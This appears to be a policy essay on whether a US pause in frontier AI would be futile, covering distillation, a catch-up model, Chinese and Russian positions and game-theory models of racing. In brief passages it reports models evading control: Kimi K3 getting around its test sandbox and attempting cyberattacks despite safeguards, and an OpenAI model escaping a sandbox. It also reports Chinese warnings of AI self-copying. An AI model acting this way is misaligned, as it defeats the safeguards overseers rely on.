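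Russia's known military uses of AI depend on small systems or foreign models. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses a small onboard Nvidia computer to search for targets by itself. The same year, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that got its attack commands from a Chinese open-weight model on Hugging Face. The team linked the malware to hackers from Russian military intelligence.

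North Korea has not released a large general model. Its universities publish some machine-learning research, and in March 2025 its state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of attack drones that it said used AI. The country's best-documented uses of AI are criminal. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities.

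North Korea may have enough money to train a large model. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost a little over $300 million, and they could finish the same trillion-weight training run in about a year. But North Korea would find it hard to buy that many restricted chips unnoticed and to recruit people who have managed such a project. Even if it succeeded, its model would probably be weaker than models that anyone can download.

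Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes if each is compressed to half a byte. About 20 H100s, costing roughly $600,000, could hold it. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The test network had no active defenders, so this is weak evidence about well-protected targets. According to The Decoder, UK AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Russia and North Korea can stay about that far behind for as long as someone else keeps publishing weights.

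They could also steal the weights of a better model. An American halt would not prevent the theft of existing models, which would remain on American computers, but there would be no new American models to steal. For Russia and North Korea, the first premise holds only if somebody else supplies the model, most likely a Chinese laboratory after an American halt.

### What followers take from the leader

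Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with much less compute. Anthropic writes that they are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, three months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about a sixteenth of the compute used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 index points, against 150 for GPT-5.

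One explanation is diffusion, the passage of knowledge from the leading developer to followers through publication, copying, open weights or theft. IFP has tried to measure how much comes from distillation. Based on the historical relation between compute and capability, a 16-fold compute advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Using experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, leaving one close to what Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain somewhat more, since they can also buy older training data and practice tasks at a fraction of the original price. It concludes that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones.

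These estimates have a weakness, because the gap would be just as small without any copying if Chinese engineers got more out of each chip. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits their growing expertise and skill at adapting models to domestic hardware. ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements, and that Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. That argument is reasonable, but IFP's estimate rests on few experiments.

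There is better evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had held some 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly on coding by agents. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese laboratories have copied most and come closest in coding, which is also the skill that AI needs to speed up AI research. The number of exchanges does not measure how much anyone learned from them.

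American companies are trying to prevent distillation of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic reports early evidence of a 90 to 99% cut in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Copying remains possible, though, because resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. When an agent writes software, the user also sees its code and actions, even if its reasoning is hidden. If the new defences work and Chinese progress depends on distillation, the gap should widen over the coming months, as Ahmed's article suggests it may.

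Open publication is harder to measure, because laboratories can learn of a promising method from a blog post or a conversation without leaving a record. Theft is also harder to measure, and neither IFP nor ChinaTalk separately estimates the effect of stolen secrets or weights.

Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian. People of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States. Qian attributes the country's appeal to plentiful compute, the chance to see frontier work and salaries about eight times as high. An American halt would end that frontier work and might lower salaries, so these researchers could leave at a higher rate than before.

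If followers depend partly on the leader's work, a halt by the leader slows them too. The effect may reach beyond China. In *America First*, mtslive considers it very plausible that pacing American laboratories would also slow open models from the rest of the world.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has turned this idea into a mathematical model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the term catch-up time for the number of months that a leader that halts would remain ahead of a follower that does not. In the simplest version, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *d*, of whatever gap remains:

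follower's speed = a + d × gap

While the leader keeps moving, the gap stays wide and there is plenty to copy. Once the leader halts, the gap narrows and less remains to copy, so the follower slows down until only its own research carries it forward. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the raw lead is:

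raw lead = u / (d × (1 + u))

Suppose the raw lead is six months and *u* is 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The raw-lead formula gives *d* = 3.9 / (6 × 4.9), or about 0.13, so diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month. The follower catches up in ln(4.9) / 0.13, or about 12 months. After six months, almost a third of the gap is left and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed. If none of its progress came from diffusion, the follower would keep its original speed and catch up after six months.

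The doubling from six months to 12 is an assumption. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates how much diffusion would reconcile them. To produce the same 12 months, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

China's actual compute suggests that it would catch up in less than 12 months. In a fuller version of Gan's model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, the follower that needs 12 months does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. China has between 6% and 11% of the leader's compute, based on the ratios of 16 to one and nine to one. Gan also models a follower with 0.27 of the leader's research capacity, which corresponds to about 7% of the leader's compute because capacity in the model grows with the square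 root of compute. That follower catches up in 9.1 months, so nine months fits China better than 12 if the rest of the model is right.

A leader that slows down but doesn't stop can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. Gan calls this speed the overtaking threshold. In the worked example, the follower's own research supplies about a fifth of its original speed, so the leader could slow by nearly 80% and keep its lead. If the leader slows further, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches its goal first.

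If the leader slowed to half speed, the gap would shrink to about 37% of its original size and then stay there. It would close entirely if the follower could keep its full speed with less and less to copy. Even if the gap held steady, the leader could not halt for as long later without being caught, because the follower would need under seven months to catch up instead of 12.

Better secrecy buys time as well. In the fuller version, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

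### What a pause does to the danger in Gan's model

Gan measures danger over the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own. When both countries race, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and puts its research compute into safety, then resumes, the chance is 29%.

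| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Chance if the follower's programme runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows throughout, with 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
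| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows whenever monthly risk would pass a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Most of the improvement comes from the safety research. Under Gan's assumptions, moving research compute into safety for a year cuts the danger at every later stage to about a ninth. A year-long pause that uses the compute to serve customers instead leaves the chance of catastrophe at 71%.

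The 29% also depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the second milestone ends the danger from the other, for example by some defensive intervention. If the follower's programme continues instead, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%, and the futility claim is close to true. Even then, if safety knowledge is shared and the follower adopts half of the leader's progress, the chance after a pause falls to 47%.

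In Gan's model, some ways of slowing down make matters worse. A cap on monthly risk and a rule that research must use older models both reduce the danger from the leader's own systems. But they slow the leader most towards the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. The rule about older models resembles Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones. In Gan's model, such a rule could backfire if only American companies followed it.

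All these percentages are based on assumptions, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the passage between the milestones takes 36 months, the best single pause leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% in a race. The comparisons between policies are more informative than the percentages. They suggest that a pause is much more useful if the leader spends it on safety research, and that its value depends heavily on what the follower does afterwards.

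### Six months, two years and six weeks

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Barnett, estimate that if only America halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That is just the size of the American lead, and it matches Gan's result for a follower that copies nothing. If Chinese laboratories do depend on American work, six months is too low and nine to 12 months is more plausible, but that is still no more than the low end of Amodei's target.

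These figures measure the time until China reaches the level at which the United States stopped. If the serious danger lies well beyond that level, the delay could be longer, because Chinese laboratories would have nobody ahead of them to copy. In Gan's model, a follower with 7% of the leader's compute would advance at about a quarter of the leader's full speed, so a step that would have taken the United States six months would take the follower about two years. Growth in Chinese compute or a large movement of researchers to China would shorten this.

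If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. They do not name that developer, but on present evidence it is unlikely to be Russian or North Korean. They also say that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's most advanced AI to superintelligence, so the danger might arrive some time after another country had caught up.

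Anthropic's six-week delay, which it announced on safety and security grounds, is much shorter than any of these periods. It is about a quarter of a six-month lead and a ninth of a 12-month catch-up time. If every American laboratory had halted for those six weeks, the follower in Gan's simple example would have closed about a fifth of the gap. But only Anthropic postponed its training run, and Chinese laboratories could keep learning from its American competitors' new models.

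## What China, Russia and North Korea say and do about stopping

In September 2026, China's government rejected the American proposal to slow down, although its documents warn that AI could escape human control. It has not offered to stop or said publicly what it would do if the United States stopped first. The second premise of the futility argument, that rivals will choose to continue, therefore depends on how one interprets a mixed record. Russia's president has ruled out a ban on AI development, and Russia and North Korea have voted against United Nations resolutions on military AI.

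### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials wrote about loss of control two years before Amodei's essay. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversaw publication of an AI safety framework. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second edition, in September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said a new principle in that edition was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which Chinese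 companies publish in large numbers.

China's leaders have since discussed the subject publicly. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned a business conference in Dalian of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. His speech was mainly about who should govern AI. Its title, given in China's Foreign Ministry's *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026), translates roughly as "Working together to build a just and reasonable system of global AI governance".

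China's leaders also have reason to worry about Chinese models. NDTV reported that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. But these official warnings don't include a level of capability at which Chinese companies should stop.

### September: a rejection and a warning on the same day

In his essay of Saturday 12 September, Amodei asked for both China's cooperation in a worldwide slowdown and tighter limits on China's chip supply. On Monday 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. He called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks Xinhua published, he did not address whether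 China would slow down if American companies did.

An editorial in the state-owned newspaper China Daily was more hostile. It called support for Amodei's plan from Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared the three companies to a club that had drafted its rules before its guest list. But it also urged China and the United States to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, and welcomed the official talks planned for later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

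The essay also came at a bad time, a few days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of maliciously distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries used national security as a pretext for denying others advanced technology, The Insider reported. Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. This gives him a reason to want American development to slow, whatever he thinks of Amodei's terms.

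On the day of Guo's reply, a standards body working under the internet regulator released the third edition of its safety framework. The framework says that AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility of the technology outrunning human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". The two earlier editions also appeared in September, so the date probably reflects a yearly schedule rather than a reply to Amodei. Still, Chinese officials described much the same danger as he did. The framework does not limit the speed of AI development, and it is guidance rather than law.

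### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Tsinghua University's CISS, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, which was to meet by November. It also announced a channel through which each government could contact the other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

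Neither measure limits what a company may train. As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that he did not want to share American technology.

The dispute over chips had worsened by the time the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. An American rule that took effect that day required licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. Companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that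 he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported.

Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when they would start or how they would be applied, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account was also general. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The official Chinese summary also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

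Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement restricts only how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep to it while training ever stronger models. Bessent also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

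The dialogue may already have stalled. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely. She said Chinese officials did not know whom they could talk to because the American cabinet was split over chip sales.

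### "Development is paramount"

The fullest Chinese response to calls for slowing down came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over any single worry, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026).

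Gao, an adviser who opposes slowing AI as a whole, would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such a rule might cover full recursive self-improvement, so he could accept a ban on that kind of research.

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, regulators who wait for proof that a system is dangerous may act too late, so they would need a wider margin of safety than Gao seems to want.

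Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He favoured strict safety rules like those in civil aviation and mandatory incident reporting, and wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Aviation regulators, however, can keep a new aircraft on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe. Applying the same rule to frontier models could slow development considerably.

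These men advise the state or study its policy but do not make that policy, and their remarks do not bind Xi. The remarks do show that open opposition to a slowdown is respectable in China, as it is in Washington.

### Controlling AI at home and limiting its capability

China's strict regulation of AI mostly serves purposes other than limiting development, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that China would accept a limit. China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022 and has rules on recommendation systems, deepfakes and chatbots. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make companies responsible for what their public services produce, including politically forbidden content. The measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could double the capability of an internal model without falling under them.

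A limit on capability would have to apply before or during training. The OpenAI model that escaped from its sandbox in 2026 had not been released, so rules about public services would not prevent a similar accident in Beijing.

Chinese rules issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave final decisions to the user. NDTV reported that the rules list "operational loss of control" among the risks. A company can meet these requirements while making its agents more capable, so "human control", as Chinese officials use the phrase, does not limit the pace of development.

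Officials also disagree about which danger comes first. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, China's security minister, that lists threats from AI. Chen put deepfakes, influence operations and other dangers to social stability first, followed by cyberattacks, and did not mention human extinction. A state whose security minister thinks this way has strong reasons to control what AI produces and who uses it, but weaker reasons to stop training larger models.

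Xi's domestic control could still make it easier to impose a limit on AI if he decided on one. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, argues that central authority over infrastructure and business may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautions that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control over AI. For now, though, China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main route to growth, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

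### The same argument, seen from Beijing

A Chinese official could argue that stopping is futile while the United States continues, and the argument would be stronger than the American version. The United States can reach dangerous capability without China, since it is ahead and has roughly ten times the compute, and its president has said it will not slow down. If China stopped, the world's most advanced programmes would be unaffected. An American halt would stop those programmes and probably slow the Chinese ones too.

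The official would also find evidence that the United States rejects common rules. *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (Newsmax, 2025) reports that Washington was opposing regulation by international bodies in late 2025, when Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to set rules for AI. In November 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. A promise from Trump might not last. His opponents won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and one analyst expects a more hostile, tit-for-tat relationship once the new members take their seats in January.

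Trump and Gao both say that their countries should not hold themselves back, and both spoke when nobody had put a verifiable offer to their governments. Their refusals show what the two countries will do without an agreement, but are much weaker evidence of what either would do with one. A government that expects its rival to race will say it must race too, even if it would prefer that both stopped.

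Trump has also changed his position in two months. He called fears of an AI takeover a hoax in September and said in November that AI might be "too super". American politicians therefore have little basis for treating China's position as permanent.

### Would China accept a slowdown?

China may be unwilling to slow down on any terms. Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not endanger after spending years closing the gap. The Five-Year Plan and Gao's speech fit this view, as does Trump's claim that Xi told him China would do nothing to limit AI. But Su was discussing a pause shaped by American companies, and Trump's account of a private conversation supports his own case against regulation.

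Beijing may instead object to the terms. Nearly every official complaint in September was about who would write the rules and whether chip controls would come with them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute, the Los Angeles Times reported. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume.

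China has more reason to refuse a slower pace of development than a common ceiling on capability. If China and the United States both halved their speed, China would stay behind by the same amount of capability, and an eight-month lag would become 16 months. If both agreed to stop at a fixed level of capability, Chinese laboratories could catch up with American ones. But China has had ample opportunity to propose fairer terms for a slowdown, which weakens this interpretation. The public proposals described here concern rules, shared benefits and a world organisation, and none includes a limit on capability.

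It is also possible that China's leaders have not decided whether to race. They are drafting a general AI law, their technical advisers take recursive self-improvement seriously, and they have agreed to talks that require little of them. But a government that had already decided to race might do the same to gain time and look responsible.

The evidence that China rejects Amodei's plan because of its terms is stronger than the evidence that it would reject any plan. Almost no evidence suggests that China would stop merely because the United States had. The second premise is therefore a strong objection to an unconditional American halt, but it is unproven as an objection to a joint halt, since neither government has made the other an offer that would test it.

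### Russia

Vladimir Putin has argued against stopping much as American politicians do. In 2017 he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", though he added that he did not want anyone to hold a monopoly. In November 2023, some months after a well-known open letter called for a pause, he told a conference in Moscow that a ban was impossible. Russia has almost no prospect of leading in AI, but he still made the disadvantage claim, arguing that if Russia banned AI, others would develop it and Russia would fall behind. In November 2025 he called for a national task force on generative AI and said that Russia could not depend on foreign models.

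Russia has also resisted new rules on military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. Later that month it adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 159 to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that states should discuss them in an established forum in Geneva, where any one state can block a decision. Russia's Defence Ministry created a department for AI in 2022, and the armed forces set up a separate branch for drones and other unmanned systems in 2025.

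Putin also joined Trump and Xi in November 2026 for the first meeting of the three. According to WGCU, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, so the talks give no evidence of Russia's position on frontier models. Votes on weapons are imperfect evidence of that position, because a government might refuse limits on its drones but accept a limit on training runs it can't afford anyway.

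### North Korea

North Korea's two votes in 2024 put it among the firmest opponents of international rules on military AI. State media reported that in September 2025 Kim Jong Un watched another test of attack drones and told officials to make the rapid development of AI for them a top priority. These reports show what Kim wants foreigners and his own people to believe about the programme, but they are poor evidence of how well the drones work. They also concern small systems built for particular weapons, which a halt on frontier training would not restrict.

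Kim Jong Un would be unlikely to give up military AI just because the United States had stopped training larger models. North Korea kept developing nuclear weapons through years of sanctions, and AI is much cheaper to use. But North Korea and Russia currently lack the means to train a frontier model, so neither could produce a new one by refusing to stop. Their choices matter more for how they use models that other countries publish or fail to protect.

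## Is racing in a state's own interest?

If China continued after the United States stopped, the futility argument would still need its third premise, that the result is as bad or worse when a rival builds the dangerous system. Many who make the argument go further and claim that any rational state must race. Researchers have examined that claim with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In their models, the claim is true only when the value of winning outweighs the danger of losing control of AI. The models give more support to a narrower claim, that a state usually does best to race if it is certain its rival will.

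### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this dilemma to set out the view it argues against. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice, and its rival faces the same table.

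| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State stops | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival stops, racing gives the state a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing gives it 2 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had stopped.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is really a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Their numbers are:

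| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State stops | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Racing is still a state's best response to a rival that races. But if the rival stops, the state gets a payoff of 10 from stopping and only 2 from racing. When both stop or both race, neither gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the outcome in which both stop, so each will stop if it is confident enough that the other will too.

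The table also shows how confident a state must be that its rival will stop. If *t* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 10*t* on average and racing is worth 1 + *t*, so the state should stop if *t* is above one in nine, or 11%. If falling behind were a disaster, worth −20 instead of 0, the state would have to be at least 72% sure that its rival would stop. Fear of a rival's lead can therefore raise the trust required above any level that two hostile governments have, although it does not turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma.

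### The prize against the risk

Suppose the rival has stopped. A state that goes on alone wins the prize if it keeps control of its system and suffers a catastrophe if it doesn't. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates the risk of losing control above which the state does better to stop as well:

threshold = value of winning / (value of winning + cost of losing control)

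The harm of losing control and the benefit of winning are both measured against a world in which nobody builds the system. The threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can own bombs without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A state that held back could not retaliate, so in his view it must race unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. He is right about retaliation, which is why racing remains the best reply to a racing rival in both tables. But 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks the harm of human extinction would be no greater than the benefit of victory.

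Some leaders might value victory highly enough to race at a risk that most citizens would reject. One reader of the post pointed out that, for an ageing ruler, superintelligence could make the difference between dying and living more or less for ever.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar dividing line. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and they compare careful development with hurried development, so their subject is closer to pacing than to stopping. Let *A* be the value of building AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x* be a careful state's chance of beating a hurried one, and *c* the harm that hurried development does to both. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if

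(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and otherwise in a game much like the trust dilemma. With invented values of 10 for first place, 2 for second and a 25% chance for the careful state, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Hurrying is then tempting against a careful rival only if the shared harm is below 2.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI, and that the harm is the same whether one country hurries or both do. Under these assumptions, if its rival is hurrying, a state that holds back doesn't reduce the harm and only lowers its own chance of building AGI. This is the futility claim, and because the model assumes it, the model can't be evidence for it.

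They also consider states that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. With the same numbers and a shared harm of 1, a single choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states begin carefully, and each will hurry permanently if it catches the other hurrying. A state that cheats gains only if AGI arrives before its rival can respond. If careful and hurried work are equally beneficial in the meantime, neither state gains by cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving within one round (the time it takes to notice cheating and react) is below half. Such an understanding weakens as AGI seems closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

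### When one state is ahead

These tables treat the two states as equals, but the United States leads China by some months. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a gap into their model. Each state either races towards superintelligence or "pauses", and the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At 0 the two are level.
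- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1, and both states bear it.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck counts. When it is close to 0, the stronger state almost always wins.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins has none. If *s* is a state's own level of safety (1 when it pauses, 0.85 when it races) and *r* is its rival's, then:

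payoff = chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

The first bracket is the value of winning after allowing for the state's own accidents, and the second is the value of losing after allowing for the rival's. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)). If only one state races, the gap shifts by 0.15 in its favor. With a gap of 0.2 and uncertainty (σ) of 0.1, the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice, 62% if only the leader pauses, and 97% if only the follower pauses.

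Each state has two thresholds for *C*, one for a rival that pauses and one for a rival that races. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *b* be (1 − s)/σ, using the racing value of *s*. A state does better to pause once *C* is above:

- W × (1 − e^(−b)) × q / (1 − s) − 1, if its rival pauses
- s × W × (e^b − 1) × q / (1 − s) − 1, if its rival races

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is 0.1, these come to about 5.18*q* − 1 and 19.7*q* − 1. The thresholds for the leader and the follower are then:

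| | Pauses if the rival pauses, once C is above | Pauses if the rival races, once C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, gap 0.2 | −0.38 (so always) | 1.35 |
| Follower, gap 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.4 |
| Leader, gap 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 |
| Follower, gap 0.1 | 2.79 | 13.4 |

The follower must fear catastrophe much more strongly before it will pause, because it has little chance of winning safely. Roussel and colleagues name the four possible situations that the thresholds produce.

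With a gap of 0.2 and *C* = 1, both states race ("Preemption"). The follower races whatever the leader does, because *C* is below both of its thresholds. The leader would pause if the follower paused, but it races when the follower races because *C* is below 1.35, its threshold in that case.

When *C* = 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to take advantage ("Subversion"). When *C* = 4, the follower pauses too, because the leader has paused and *C* is above 3.56 ("Safe Harmony"). With a smaller gap of 0.1 and *C* = 3, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause ("Trust"), as in Katzke and Futerman's table.

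The case of *C* = 2 is relevant to the futility claim because the leader removes more than half of the danger by acting alone, purely out of self-interest. Against a racing follower, it scores 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but also lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to less than 6%, because only the follower's victories are then dangerous.

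That result depends on what "pausing" means. A paused state in this model keeps building superintelligence as safely as it can, and often finishes first, which would ordinarily be called pacing. The model has no outcome in which nobody builds the system. If the leader instead stopped and the follower raced on until it succeeded, the chance of a catastrophe would be 15%, the same as if both had raced, and the leader would have given up its chance of winning. With these numbers, racing would be better for the leader than stopping, however large *C* was. In this model, a leader therefore has good reason to be careful when its rival is not, but no reason to stop alone if the rival is sure to finish and is as careless as the leader would have been.

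Small changes in the other quantities move the thresholds a lot. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the follower's lower threshold falls from 3.56 to 1.57, and both states pause at *C* = 2. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the same threshold falls to 2.19. Nobody knows how to measure the gap or the uncertainty on these scales, so nobody can use the model to determine which situation the United States and China are in.

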